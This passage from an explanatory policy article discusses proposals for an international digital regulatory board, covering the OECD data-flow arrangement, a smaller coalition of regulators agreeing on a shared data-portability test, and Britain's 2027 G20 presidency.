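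The closest thing governments have created to the board is a small arrangement at the OECD. G7 leaders endorsed it in 2023 to carry forward Japan's idea of "data free flow with trust", which Fay had cited in 2019 as a sign that the G20 was ready. The arrangement brings officials and outside experts together to address obstacles to moving data between countries. It does not cover competition or consumer protection, or publicly review whether its members have changed their laws.

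AI bodies have therefore taken on the part of the proposal that attracts the most attention and left the routine part undone. No institution would handle Ana's transfer from the first complaint to the final review.

### A smaller beginning

Supporters of a digital board could instead begin with a few willing regulators and one or two subjects, and expand later. Fay's 2020 slides describe this as a "coalition of the willing". The FSB's history suggests this approach, because its predecessor had little influence but had staff, contacts and procedures that the G20 could build on when the crisis came.

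Such a group could do some of its work without the United States as a member. The EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and South Korea are all valuable markets, and a company that had built a transfer tool for users there could offer it elsewhere at little extra cost. Regulators in these markets would need to agree on one test of whether a transfer had worked, and each would then enforce it under its existing law. Members would still risk American tariffs, though a shared technical test is less likely to provoke them than a tax or a law on online speech.

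Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. It has experience of coordinating these regulators at home, and Bailey, the FSB's chair, is also governor of the Bank of England. If the British government put a portability pilot on the G20's agenda, that would be the first real evidence of a revival since 2023. It had not announced one by early December.
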